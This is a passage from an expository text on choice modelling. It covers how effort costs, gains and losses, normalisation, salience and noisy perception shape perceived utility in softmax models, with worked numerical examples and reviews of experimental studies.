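People accepted fewer offers as the effort rose and more as the reward rose. They had earned the reward in over 80 percent of training rounds, and their success rate at each level didn't predict their choices, so they seem to have been avoiding the effort rather than the risk of failing.

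To fit softmax to such data, researchers assume that the easy option is worth 1 and the offer is worth its reward R minus k for each unit of effort E. The log-odds of accepting are then β(R − kE − 1), and the researchers find the k and β that make the person's actual choices most probable. The data can separate k and β because the rewards are in credits. β is the rise in log-odds for each extra credit, and k is the number of credits that make up for one more unit of effort. This assumes that utility rises linearly with credits.

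Lim, Fansher and Hélie used real money in *Do cognitive and physical effort costs affect choice behavior similarly?* In their physical task, 123 students chose between 30 key presses for $1 and 100 key presses for between $1.25 and $5.35. In their mental task, students followed one of three identical squares as the squares changed places, and the hard version had more and faster moves. Success earned the reward only with a probability p that students saw in advance, so the easy version had a utility of p and the hard version a utility of pR − E, where R is the hard version's reward and E is the effort cost. Among the students whose choices in both tasks fitted a single effort cost, E averaged about $1 and β about 3. With those values, a student would choose the hard version 82 percent of the time when R was $4 and p was 0.5. The hard version also took longer, so E may partly reflect the extra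 time.

### Subtracting a cost or dividing the reward

Researchers mostly use three formulas for the worth of an effortful reward:

| Form | Worth of acting | Effect of each further unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R − kE | Always the same |
| Parabolic | R − kE² | Grows |
| Hyperbolic | R/(1 + kE) | Shrinks |

The hyperbolic form comes from research on delay, where adding a week to a short wait matters more than adding it to a long one. The choice of formula affects which forms are worth shortening. With a parabolic penalty of 0.1 × E², where E is the number of pages, cutting a ten-page form to nine pages raises utility by 1.9, and cutting a two-page form to one page raises it by 0.3. With a hyperbolic formula, a reward of 10 and a k of 1, the same cuts raise utility by about 0.1 and 1.7.

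The formulas also differ in how effort combines with the reward. Suppose the reward is 10, doing nothing is worth 3 and β is 1. Subtracting a cost of 8 and dividing by 5 both make acting worth 2, so the person acts 27 percent of the time. If the reward changes and the effort doesn't, the predictions come apart:

| Reward | Chance of acting, 8 subtracted | Chance of acting, divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
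| 5 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.73 |

If effort is subtracted from reward, each extra unit of reward adds 1 to the log-odds of acting, however hard the task, but if effort divides the reward, each unit adds only 0.2, as if β had fallen to a fifth of its value. Paying people more therefore does much less to get them to act on a hard task under division.

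Division also keeps a positive reward positive, however large the divisor. If doing nothing is worth zero, softmax therefore predicts that people will act more than half the time, even if the task is exhausting. Subtraction can make acting worse than doing nothing, which is more realistic. Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017) similarly argue in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* that even a long-delayed reward is better than nothing, but people might pay to avoid a sufficiently hard task.

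If the alternative to a task always has the same value, the reward at which a person becomes willing to do the task can't show whether effort subtracts from the reward or divides it. For example, if doing nothing is worth 3 and the person becomes willing at a reward of 11, the effort might subtract 8 from the reward or divide it by 11/3. But if the alternative improves from 3 to 6, the threshold should rise to 14 under subtraction and to 22 under division. For this reason, Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, recommend fixing the effortful reward and varying the effortless one.

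### Which formula fits physical and mental effort

For squeezing a handle, the evidence favours formulas in which extra effort lowers a reward's value more when the effort is already high. In a 2013 experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, which Białaszek and colleagues summarise, the parabolic formula fitted best for 18 of 24 people, the linear one for 5 and the hyperbolic one for 1. Klein-Flügge and colleagues had 23 people choose between rewards that required a 12-second grip, and separately between rewards that came after delays of up to 75 weeks. A curve that is flat at low effort and then steepens predicted 84 percent of the effort choices, compared with 77 percent for the hyperbolic formula. The hyperbolic formula fitted the delay choices better.

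These comparisons are weaker evidence about whether effort is subtracted from reward or divides it, because the parabolic formula both subtracts effort and has the opposite curvature to the hyperbolic one. Klein-Flügge and colleagues' best-fitting curve multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with effort, but a formula that subtracts a power of effort did almost as well, and they leave the question open. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, which measured people's energy use from the air they breathed out, found that subtraction did better than the hyperbolic formula for 17 of 20 people. The difference in curvature may explain some of this result too.

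It is less clear how mental effort reduces the value of a reward. Chong and colleagues compared 36 models and found that in the best one, value fell parabolically with grip effort and hyperbolically with the effort of switching attention. Białaszek and colleagues asked 114 people to imagine earning money by squeezing a gripper or adding four-digit numbers 30 to 150 times. They concluded instead that value follows a power function for both kinds of effort, R − kEˢ, where R is the reward and E is the effort. In this function, each additional unit of effort reduces value more than the last.

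Their conclusion is weaker than it looks. The power function fit best when they summed the fit over all participants, but it used two adjustable parameters for every five data points. Under one of the two penalties they applied for extra parameters, the simple parabola was the best model for more individuals than any other. For the small and medium rewards, the median exponent s was also below 1, which means that each added unit of effort takes less away from the reward's value than the one before. The disagreement about mental effort is hard to draw much from anyway, because a curve's shape depends on the units on its horizontal axis, and six switches of attention and 150 sums have no common scale.

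The same data suggest that effort reduces a reward's value by neither a fixed amount of money nor a fixed share. If the parabolic curve fitted to the median answers is correct, the hypothetical task of doing 150 sums took about 46 złotys (58 percent) off the value of an 80-złoty reward and about 510 złotys (17 percent) off a 3,000-złoty one. This could be because people subtract a fixed amount of utility for the effort, but each extra złoty adds less utility as the reward grows. In the extreme case where utility is the logarithm of money, subtracting a fixed amount of utility is exactly the same as taking a fixed share off the money. An analyst therefore can't settle how effort enters the decision without also settling how utility rises with money.

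### Whether the same people avoid both kinds of effort

If a general laziness made people avoid effort, those who demand a lot of money for physical work would also demand a lot for mental work. Chong and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of 0.22 between the two, while Białaszek and colleagues found correlations between 0.23 and 0.53, depending on the rewards. Chong and colleagues tested only 34 people, so their result is compatible with correlations from about −0.1 to 0.5, and the studies don't really conflict. The correlations in Białaszek and colleagues' larger study may also be higher because participants answered both sets of questions on the same kind of paper form. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* reported a correlation of 0.05, but its result was compatible with anything from −0.24 to 0.35.

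Lim and colleagues' results seem more favourable to a common cost. A model with one effort cost and one β for both tasks best described 61 of their 123 students. Another 16 showed no sign of an effort cost, and for the other 46 the best model had at least one number that differed between the tasks. But when two models fitted a student about equally well, Lim and colleagues chose the simpler one. With 48 choices per task, the method could have missed moderate differences in cost for many students. How someone responds to physical effort is therefore probably weak evidence about how they will respond to a long form.

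### Gains and losses

People will do more mental work to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount. In the gain version of an experiment by Massar, Pu and colleagues (2020), *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, 30 people were offered $10 for a dull attention task of 5 to 30 minutes, or less money for one minute of it. In the loss version, they received $10 first and could keep it all by doing the long task or give some back and do the short one. The final amounts were the same, but people gave up more money to avoid the work in the gain version. In the first experiment, this difference was clear only among people who did the gain version first. It also appeared in a second experiment that mixed gains and losses from trial to trial, and in a third with a memory task.

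Once people were doing the attention task, however, losses didn't make them try harder. About 60 percent of their responses beat the target time under both versions. The wording seems to have had more effect on which work people agreed to do than on how well they did it.

O'Brien and Ahmed (2019), in *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making*, tested whether people value gains and losses in effort differently. Eighteen people moved a robotic arm against a moderate resistance, and could accept a 50–50 gamble between a lighter and a heavier one. They disliked increases in resistance more than they liked equal decreases, especially for the largest changes on a second day of testing. Loss aversion isn't needed to explain this, because it can also happen if effort rises faster than resistance. In the best-fitting model, effort grew with about the 1.6th power of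 resistance, so doubling the resistance added twice as much effort as removing it saved. Once the model allowed for this, people gave slightly less weight to increases in effort than to decreases, although the same people were averse to losing money.

Both results fit a softmax model in which the wording changes the value of the money but not the effort cost. Massar and colleagues note, though, that earlier studies of loss aversion and effort had mixed results.

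### Why mental effort has a cost

Squeezing a handle uses energy and tires the muscles, but the reason concentrating feels effortful is less obvious. In 2013, the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling reflects an opportunity cost. Attention and working memory can serve only a few purposes at a time, so using them for one task means giving up the next-best use. On this account, the feeling of effort comes from comparing the value of the present task with that of the alternative. Filling in a form should therefore feel harder with a phone on the desk, because using the phone is a better alternative than staring at the wall.

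The *expected value of control*, which Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in the same year, compares different amounts of concentration. For each intensity of control c, the person weighs the likely outcomes against a cost that rises with c:

EVC(c) = Σ P(o given c) × V(o) − Cost(c), with the sum over the possible outcomes o.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, and low, medium and high concentration give a 50, 80 and 90 percent chance of getting it. If the effort subtracts 0, 2 and 4 from the expected value, the results are 5, 6 and 5, so medium concentration is best. If a correct answer is worth 30, the results are 15, 22 and 23, so high concentration is best.

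To compare the theories, researchers could change the alternatives while keeping the task the same. The task should feel harder when something more attractive is available if the cost is an opportunity cost, but not if the cost depends only on the intensity of control. Researchers could also make the task harder while leaving people nothing else worth thinking about. The cost should then rise steeply only if concentration is costly in itself. Chong and colleagues' results slightly favour an intrinsic cost, since people gave up credits to avoid extra switches of attention even though every round took 14 seconds. But a harder round also leaves less room for daydreaming, so an opportunity cost could explain this too.

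The two theories may be compatible, because the expected value of control doesn't specify where Cost(c) comes from, and it could be an opportunity cost. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (Yang and Holroyd, 2026) describes another possible source, the metabolic waste that intense control is hypothesized to produce in the brain. If that is the source, the cost should build up over a long session and persist after the person changes tasks, regardless of what else the person could be doing.

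The source of the cost matters for the relative-utility account because an opportunity cost is easy to count twice. Suppose filling in a form is worth 6, looking at a phone is worth 4, and β is 1. Softmax already compares the two and predicts that the person fills in the form 88 percent of the time. If the analyst also subtracts an effort cost of 4 from the form's value to represent the lost time on the phone, the prediction falls to 12 percent. On Kurzban and colleagues' theory, much of what people call effort is the value of the other options in the choice set, so the model doesn't need a separate term for it.

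### When effort makes an outcome more valuable

All the formulas so far assume that effort can only lower an option's value. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (2025), tested this with 91 people, who chose repeatedly between a sum of money and a mug worth 15 złotys. Getting the mug involved climbing 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs. The sum rose whenever a person chose the mug and fell whenever they chose the money, so it approached the amount they considered equal to the mug.

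Some people considered effort still to come: they could climb the stairs and get the mug, or take the money. Others considered effort already spent: they had supposedly climbed the stairs and owned the mug, and could keep it or sell it. In the imagined version, the stairs, the mug and the money were all hypothetical. In the experienced version, people first climbed 270 steps on a machine, saw the mug, and knew that they would receive the result of one of their choices. The estimated effect of more stairs on choosing the mug was:

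| | Effort still to come | Effort already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Experienced | −0.19 | +0.10 |

A model that treats effort only as a cost predicts a negative effect for effort still to come and no effect for effort already spent, because selling the mug doesn't undo the climb. The positive effect of effort already spent contradicts this prediction, although its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.19, barely excludes zero. People may have reasoned that something they had worked for must be good, or they may have wanted to justify the work.

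This result is weaker than it sounds because the experienced version varied only the number of steps in the instructions. Everyone in it had climbed the same 270 steps before making any choices, without knowing what the climb was for. The experimenters then told them in one block of choices that they had earned the mug with 45 steps, in another with 115, and so on. Marcowski and colleagues acknowledge that the choices weren't tied to the effort people had made, and suggest having people experience each level of effort.

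To describe individuals, they proposed a model with a benefit of effort as well as a cost. For an outcome of nominal value x,

worth = x × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂],

where E is the effort. The term with δ₁ is the benefit and the term with δ₂ is the cost. The exponents γ₁ and γ₂ set how quickly each grows, and ω sets the balance between them. Softmax then compares this worth with the money. One of the paper's example curves has ω = 0.5, δ₁ = 4, γ₁ = 1.5, δ₂ = 3 and γ₂ = 3, with E running from 0 to 1. A 15-złoty mug is then worth 15 złotys with no effort, 25 at about three quarters of the maximum effort, and 22.5 at the maximum. Other settings produce curves that only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise.

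Marcowski and colleagues fitted each model to 70 percent of a person's choices and predicted the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. Their model predicted 73 percent of choices correctly for effort still to come and 71 percent for effort already spent. The best of seven other models reached 67 percent for both. Their model also did better than the others after a penalty for its extra parameters. When the models were compared person by person, though, it ranked first in only about a third of cases.

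The fitted curves varied a great deal from person to person:

| Shape of the curve | Effort still to come | Effort already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Always falls | 41% | 25% |
| Always rises | 8% | 16% |
| Changes direction | 51% | 59% |

Some of the curves probably change direction only because of noise. People faced each number of stairs in a separate block, so someone who briefly cared more about money would undervalue the mug throughout that block. The curve would bend at that point, and predicting held-out choices from the same block wouldn't expose the error. The bends would be more convincing if the same people showed them again on another day.

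In the model, ω, δ₁ and δ₂ enter only through the products ωδ₁ and (1 − ω)δ₂, so choices can't determine ω. For example, halving ω and doubling δ₁ leaves the benefit unchanged, and a suitable change in δ₂ keeps the cost unchanged too. Marcowski and colleagues report that ω was higher for effort already spent, and take this to mean that the benefit of effort had more influence. The estimates of ω can't support that conclusion, though the shapes of the curves may.

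Other research suggests that effort sometimes adds value. Marcowski and colleagues cite the *IKEA effect*, in which people value furniture more if they assembled it, and the *martyrdom effect*, in which people donate more to charity when they expect discomfort or effort. A charity that made giving as easy as possible could therefore lose some donors. But the benefit may depend on who gets the reward. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026) reports that working for a reward raised its value when people kept it and lowered it when it went to someone else.

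People may also learn to like effort. In *The pleasure of effort* (2025), people rewarded for trying hard, measured by cardiovascular response, later sought out more demanding tasks. Practice alone may not be enough, since *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026) found no such change in students.

None of this refutes the relative-utility account, because an analyst can add the benefit of effort to the utility of acting. But if effort can raise or lower utility, depending on the person, the amount of effort and whether the work is already over, the account loses one of its more useful predictions, that making a task easier will lead more people to do it.

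### Very small payments

A small payment could also discourage people by making a favour feel like a badly paid job. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that students paid a tiny amount for each correct answer on a test did worse than students paid nothing extra.

*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) found no sign of this in a much larger experiment with 18 different incentives. Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and some earned a bonus for every 100 points they scored. A bonus of 1 cent raised the number of presses by 33 percent over no bonus, and 10 cents raised it by another 7 percent. Even a tenth of a cent, about 2 cents for the whole task, raised it by 24 percent over no bonus.

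A simple cost model predicts this last result. Suppose a worker gets satisfaction s and payment p from each unit of effort e, and chooses e to maximise (s + p)e − c(e), where c(e) is the cost of effort. The worker stops when the marginal cost equals the gain from another unit, so c′(e) = s + p. If c′(e) is a power of e, and s is tiny compared with the payments, every tenfold increase in pay raises effort by the same percentage. Going from 1 cent to 10 cents raised effort by 7 percent, so going from a tenth of a cent to 1 cent should also raise it by 7 percent. Effort at 1 cent was 1.33 times effort with no bonus, so the model predicts that a tenth of a cent raises effort by 24 percent over no bonus (1.33/1.07 = 1.24), which matches the observed rise.

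This requires an exponent of about 34, since 10 to the power 1/34 is 1.07. The marginal disutility of pressing keys is therefore negligible up to a certain speed and then rises steeply, as one would expect if people can only move their fingers so fast. It would be badly wrong here to assume that disutility is linear in effort, or even quadratic.

The experiment measured how hard people worked after they had accepted a paid job, so it is weaker evidence about whether someone will agree to a request. A colleague who was about to help for free may see an offer of two cents as an insult, even if a paid worker would see it as a bonus.

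## How perceived utility differs from stated value

Analysts who fit softmax usually enter a stated or measured value for each option, such as a sum of money, a tool's accuracy or an average rating of benefit. People respond to perceived utility, which is what each option seems to be worth to them at that moment, and this can differ a lot from the value entered. If a shop doubles a reward from £10 to £20 and hardly any more people respond, β may be low, or £20 may not feel like twice as much as £10.

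Several theories describe how an option's stated value, x, becomes its perceived utility, u. Softmax can then convert u, as usual, into a probability of acting.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. This is often what they have now or what they expected to have. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value function of a typical person from choices between gambles:

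u = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and u = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

In prospect theory, each extra pound counts for slightly less than the one before, and a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. People also overweight small probabilities.

Suppose that renewing a membership early takes effort worth 3 units, that £2 is at stake, and that β is 1. If the club calls the £2 a discount for renewing early, getting it feels worth 1.84, and 24 percent of members renew early. If the club calls it a surcharge for renewing late, avoiding it feels worth 4.14, and 76 percent renew early. A softmax that uses pounds as utility predicts 27 percent in both cases, because the amount is the same. Experiments by Massar and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, with people doing more mental work to keep money than to earn it.

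The reference point can also reverse a preference. Imagine someone who has lost £200 today and can either get £100 back for certain or take a 50 percent chance of getting it all back. Measured from this morning, the sure option is a loss of £100, with a utility of −129, and the gamble has a utility of −119. With a β of 0.1, the person gambles 74 percent of the time. Measured from now, both options are gains, worth 58 and 53, and the person gambles only 39 percent of the time. (These figures leave out the weighting of probabilities.)

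Glimcher's *Efficiently irrational* uses the trader Nick Leeson to illustrate how people take more risk when they are below their reference point. Leeson's bets grew riskier as his hidden losses mounted, and the losses eventually reached £827 million and bankrupted Barings Bank. The case is weaker evidence than it seems because, once the losses were large enough to end Leeson's career, losing more made little difference to him personally, while winning the money back might have saved him. The theory is difficult to use mainly because the reference point is, as Glimcher says, hidden and internal, so an analyst who picks it after seeing the choice can explain whichever choice the person made.

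### Dividing each option's worth by the others

Divisive normalisation comes from research on vision. A neuron can fire only so fast, and cells in the visual cortex respond to a signal's strength relative to the signals around it. If the parts of the brain that represent worth do the same, then

u(a) = x(a) / (σ + w × (Σ x(b)^r)^(1/r)), with the sum over every b in the set.

Here σ is a constant, w sets how strongly the whole set affects perceived utility, and r sets how much the largest values dominate the sum. When w is zero, perceived utility is proportional to stated value, whatever else is in the set.

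Take two options worth 5 and 4, with σ, w and r all at 1 and a β of 10. The divisor is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, so the perceived utilities are 0.5 and 0.4. A third option worth 3 raises the divisor to 13 and shrinks the contrast between the first two from 0.10 to 0.08:

| Third option | Best chosen | Second chosen | Third chosen | Odds of best against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% | – | 2.7 |
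| Worth 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Worth 3 | 60% | 28% | 13% | 2.2 |

Luce's rule would keep the odds at 2.7. The second option's share rises slightly, which violates regularity, but a third option can never make the second-best option more popular than the best. *Pairwise Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2017) applies the division to one attribute and one pair of options at a time, so the theory can account for the compromise and attraction effects.

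Dividing every utility by 13 instead of 10 has the same effect as lowering β, so normalisation is a softmax whose sensitivity depends on the set of options. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) prove in *Rational Imprecision* that this is equivalent to the utility-plus-entropy model with a different weight on entropy in each set. In their general version, the divisor can be any positive number, so moving from one set to another must multiply the log-odds of every pair the two sets share by the same factor. This restricts what the model can fit in larger sets. But a choice between acting and doing nothing has only one pair, so a free divisor can fit any probability between 50 and 100 percent for the option with the higher utility.

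The specific formula is easier to contradict. If both options in the example become worth 10 more, the divisor rises to 30 and the formula predicts that people will choose the better one only 58 percent of the time. Yet *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (Shevlin et al., 2022) defends experiments in which people chose quickly and accurately between highly valued options. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* develops a rival formula that divides by the gap between the best and worst options in the set. If a third option worth 1 is added to the original example, that gap is 4 and the contrast between the first two options is 0.25. Raising the third option's value to 3 narrows the gap to 2 and doubles the contrast to 0.5, so this formula predicts that a better third option makes people more accurate.

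### A third snack

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher tested normalisation in 2013 with 40 people who had not eaten for four hours. *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie) describes the design. People first bid up to $4 for each of 30 snacks, twice per snack, under rules that made it best to bid what the snack was worth to them. They then chose one snack from each of 250 sets of three, which contained two of their ten favourites and one of the other twenty. One randomly selected bid or choice was carried out, and for an hour afterwards people could eat only snacks they had got from the experiment.

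As the third snack's value rose, people became less likely to choose their best snack over their second-best, as normalisation predicts. They became somewhat more likely to choose the best again when the third snack was nearly as good as the other two. People who bid relatively high for their third snacks also chose their best snack nearly 20 percent less often than other people. This comparison is less convincing because their top two snacks may also have been closer in value.

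Webb and colleagues refitted all 10,000 choices. Ordinary softmax gave a typical probability of 44.1 percent to the snack people chose. A probit with correlated noise gave 45.1 percent, and a normalisation model with the same number of parameters gave 45.5 percent. With so many choices, these differences are probably not due to chance, but they would hardly matter for predicting a choice.

The estimates of r are a bigger worry. In the model just mentioned, r was about 26, so the divisor depends almost entirely on the best option, and a better third snack would barely change the contrast between the other two. Other versions put r at 3.5 and 0.7. The data are therefore better evidence that sensitivity falls when the set contains something valuable than that the third option causes the fall. In normalisation's favour, estimates from this experiment predicted choices in a second one, with sets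 of different sizes, better than a probit fitted directly to the second experiment.

In 2020 the psychologist Sebastian Gluth and colleagues repeated the study with more than 100 people, using the original team's materials and a preregistered plan. The third snack's value had no effect on how often people chose the best snack over the second-best. In *How does value distract?*, Summerfield and Dumbalska call this a convincing failure to replicate, and add that Gluth's team found a weakness in one of the original analyses that may have made a positive result more likely. The two teams later disagreed about the analysis of the new data. When Gluth's team allowed w to be positive or negative, very few people in their eye-tracking experiment had the positive w that normalisation requires.

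But a better third snack did slow people down. *How do we decide between (too) many options?*, an account from the replication team, attributes this to attention. People try to ignore the worst snack, and the worse it is, the sooner they stop looking at it. This saves time without making them more accurate. The monkeys in the 2013 paper showed a stronger effect even though they chose about ten times faster than the people did, so attention is a less likely explanation for them. Nobody in this exchange challenged the monkey data.

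### When the analyst has the wrong utility

A similar dispute arose over experiments in which people chose between two gambles while a third was visible but unavailable. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports effects in both directions in data from three sites. A more valuable third gamble made hard choices more accurate but tended to make easy ones less accurate.

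Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed data from 144 people and found a simpler explanation for the improvement. The experiments also included trials with the same two gambles but no third one. People were more accurate on these trials when the third gamble in the matching trials was worth more. The absent gamble can't have caused this, so its value must have been correlated with something about the other two.

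The earlier analyses assumed that people multiply the prize by the chance of winning, but people behaved more as if they added the two. For example, a 90 percent and an 80 percent chance of £1 differ by 10p in expected value, as do a 50 percent and a 30 percent chance of 50p. If people add the prize in pounds to the probability, the gap is 0.1 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second, so the second choice seems easier. These easier pairs happened to appear more often with valuable third gambles, which made it look as if a better third gamble improved accuracy. When the model used additive utilities, a better third gamble made people modestly less accurate. A wrong assumption about perceived utility can therefore look like evidence that an option's utility depends on the other options available.

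### Salient differences

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed that people give extra weight to whichever attribute of an option stands out. In their theory, an attribute stands out when its level y is far from the average level ȳ across the available options, relative to the size of both. A simple measure of this is |y − ȳ|/(y + ȳ).

Suppose a customer is buying a £10 lamp and the shop offers a better one for £20. The customer values the cheaper lamp's quality at £20 and the better lamp's at £30. Each lamp is therefore worth £10 more than its price, and ordinary softmax predicts that half of customers will upgrade. The average price is £15 and the average quality is £25. For the better lamp, price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14, and quality has a salience of 5/55, or 0.09. Price is also more salient than quality for the cheaper lamp. If customers give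 the less salient attribute half its normal weight, the better lamp is worth 15 − 20 = −5 and the cheaper one 10 − 10 = 0. With a β of 0.2, softmax then predicts that 27 percent will upgrade.

If another shop charges £40 more for each lamp, the £10 difference between £50 and £60 is much less noticeable, so quality becomes the salient attribute. The better lamp is then worth 30 − 30 = 0 and the cheaper one 20 − 25 = −5, so 73 percent of buyers choose the better lamp. Salience can therefore change which option most people take, whereas normalisation of overall worth only changes how random their choices are.

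Some evidence supports a role for attention. *The influence of attention on value integration* reports that extreme numbers captured people's attention while they judged streams of values. This doesn't show that people overweight extreme numbers when making a purchase, or that the weights follow this formula.

Another group of theories weights an attribute by the range of its levels in the choice set. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, tested this by adding a second decoy within the existing range. Under these theories, the weights should have stayed the same, but the target's share relative to its competitor fell. This counts against weighting by range. It doesn't refute salience theory, because salience depends on the average level, and a new option within the range can still change that.

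### Noisy perception of magnitudes

People may also misjudge the size of a reward. In a model by the economists Mel Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford, the mind registers the logarithm of an amount with some noise. Since the signal is unreliable, the best guess combines it with what the person knows about typical amounts. If m is the typical amount, then on average

ln u = α ln x + (1 − α) ln m, or u = x^α × m^(1 − α).

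The weight α is s²/(s² + n²), where s is the spread of the logarithms of the amounts the person usually meets and n is the standard deviation of the noise. Noisier perception lowers α and pulls every perceived amount towards the typical one. The noise also makes the same amount seem larger at some times than at others, so it could account for some of the randomness that β represents in softmax.

Suppose the typical reward is £10, α is 0.5, a task takes effort worth £10, doing nothing is worth zero and β is 0.2:

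| Reward | What it feels like | Chance of acting, using the stated reward | Chance of acting, using the perceived reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £7.07 | 27% | 36% |
| £10 | £10.00 | 50% | 50% |
| £20 | £14.14 | 88% | 70% |
| £40 | £20.00 | 99.8% | 88% |

An analyst who assumed that people perceive rewards correctly would attribute the weak response to a low β. The two explanations make different predictions when the typical reward changes. If it rises to £40, a £10 reward feels like £20, and people should act more often for the same money. A low β implies no such change, while normalisation implies that people would act less often, because an option seems worth less when the options around it are more valuable.

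Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, measured perceived value before people chose. They had 98 people learn what three coloured coins were worth, in dots on a screen. The two better coins were worth 55 and 50 dots, or 50 and 45, and the third was worth 18 or 40. When the third coin was worth 40, people gave lower estimates for both better coins, as normalisation predicts. A pull towards the average of the three coins would have raised the estimates, though people may have taken their idea of a typical amount from the whole session.

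The estimated gap between the two better coins narrowed only slightly (p = 0.044), and choices between them did not reliably change. Whether the third coin was available at the time also made no difference. A coin's perceived value depended on which other coins people had learned about alongside it. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos suggest that people judge a coin by how often it wins comparisons with the others in memory. With their illustrative settings, a 50-dot coin wins 83 percent of its comparisons with an 18-dot coin but 62 percent with a 40-dot coin, so it seems worth less beside the 40-dot coin.

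Misjudged numbers can explain only part of the inconsistency in people's choices. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) compares choices about giving money to others with a task of judging whether one number was more than half of another. People were much more consistent in the number task, where everyone used the same threshold of one half. When giving money, people differ in how generous they are and may be unsure of their own threshold.

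### Cognitive uncertainty and weak responses to incentives

Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether their decision is the best one for them. Researchers measure it by asking people how unsure they are. Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, use it to explain why people treat different probabilities as more alike than they are, the pattern behind prospect theory's probability weighting. Someone unsure how to use a probability falls back partly on an intermediate default.

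Suppose the default is 50 percent and the person gives the stated probability a weight of 0.7. A 10 percent chance then feels like 22 percent, and a 90 percent chance feels like 78 percent. If the prize is £10, the effort is as bad as losing £5 and β is 0.5, raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent increases the probability of acting from 20 to 80 percent. Without the default, it would rise from 12 to 88 percent.

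In *Behavioral Attenuation* (2025), Enke, Graeber and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 30 experiments on decisions about such things as saving, effort, purchases, taxes and forecasts. They measured elasticity, the percentage change in a decision for a 1 percent change in something that should affect it, such as a price or a wage. In 93 percent of the experiments, people who were less certain of their decisions had lower elasticities. Where a problem had an objectively correct answer, people always responded less than they should have.

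Enke and colleagues report in the 2026 version that people responded more strongly near simple points, where the best decision is obvious (a wage of zero, for example). Further away, they became less certain and their responses weakened. A single β or α would not capture this variation. For example, raising a payment from nothing to £5 could have a large effect on whether people act, while raising it from £35 to £40 could have almost none, even if the extra £5 were equally useful to them both times.

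Inattention could also explain the link between uncertainty and weak responses, because someone who pays little attention may both answer at random and admit to being unsure. On a scale from 0 to 100, random answers average 50, so they pull the group's average towards the middle even if nobody deliberately falls back on a default. Experiments that make the same decision easier or harder are therefore better evidence about cause than comparisons between people.

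The difficulty of comparing options may also affect choices and valuations differently. In the model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people who find two options hard to compare choose more randomly but still pick the better one more than half the time. When they value an option against a list of prices, the same difficulty pulls their answers towards the centre of the list. An analyst could then infer two different perceived utilities for the same option, one from choices and one from valuations.

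### The danger of circularity

If an analyst infers perceived utility from the choice it is supposed to explain, no choice can contradict the relative-utility account. Suppose someone ignores an offer of £50 for ten minutes' work. The analyst can say that the work must have seemed worse than losing £50. If the person accepts the next day, the analyst can say that the work must have come to seem easier. The analyst can also fit response rates by setting the utility gap to match whatever log-odds the data show, but a gap chosen to fit the rates doesn't explain them.

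The theories of perception reduce this freedom only if something other than the choice fixes their parameters. With a movable reference point, a free divisor for each set or a new α for each person, they can fit almost any result. Bids work well for this purpose because people make them before choosing and consider each item separately. In the snack experiments, the bids fixed the value of every snack, so the prediction about the third snack's effect could turn out to be wrong, as it did for Gluth's team.

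Bids and choices can disagree. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have reported preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that these reversals don't prove that people lack stable preferences, as many researchers had concluded. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer gamble, but choices are noisier than prices. People might then choose the safer gamble 60 percent of the time and price it above the riskier one 90 percent of the time, even though their preference is the same in both tasks.

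In 70 to 80 percent of 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent papers, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when giving valuations. But only 20 percent of the earlier experiments and 12 percent of the recent ones had results that differed reliably from what stable preferences allow, even under the strictest assumptions tested about noise and differences between people.

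That test is lenient, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge, because stable preferences are compatible with half or more of all possible combinations of the two rates. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and assumed normally distributed noise and preferences, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. A bid is therefore a useful outside measure of perceived utility, but it may not exactly match the utility behind a choice.

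### Response times, gaze and choices in other sets

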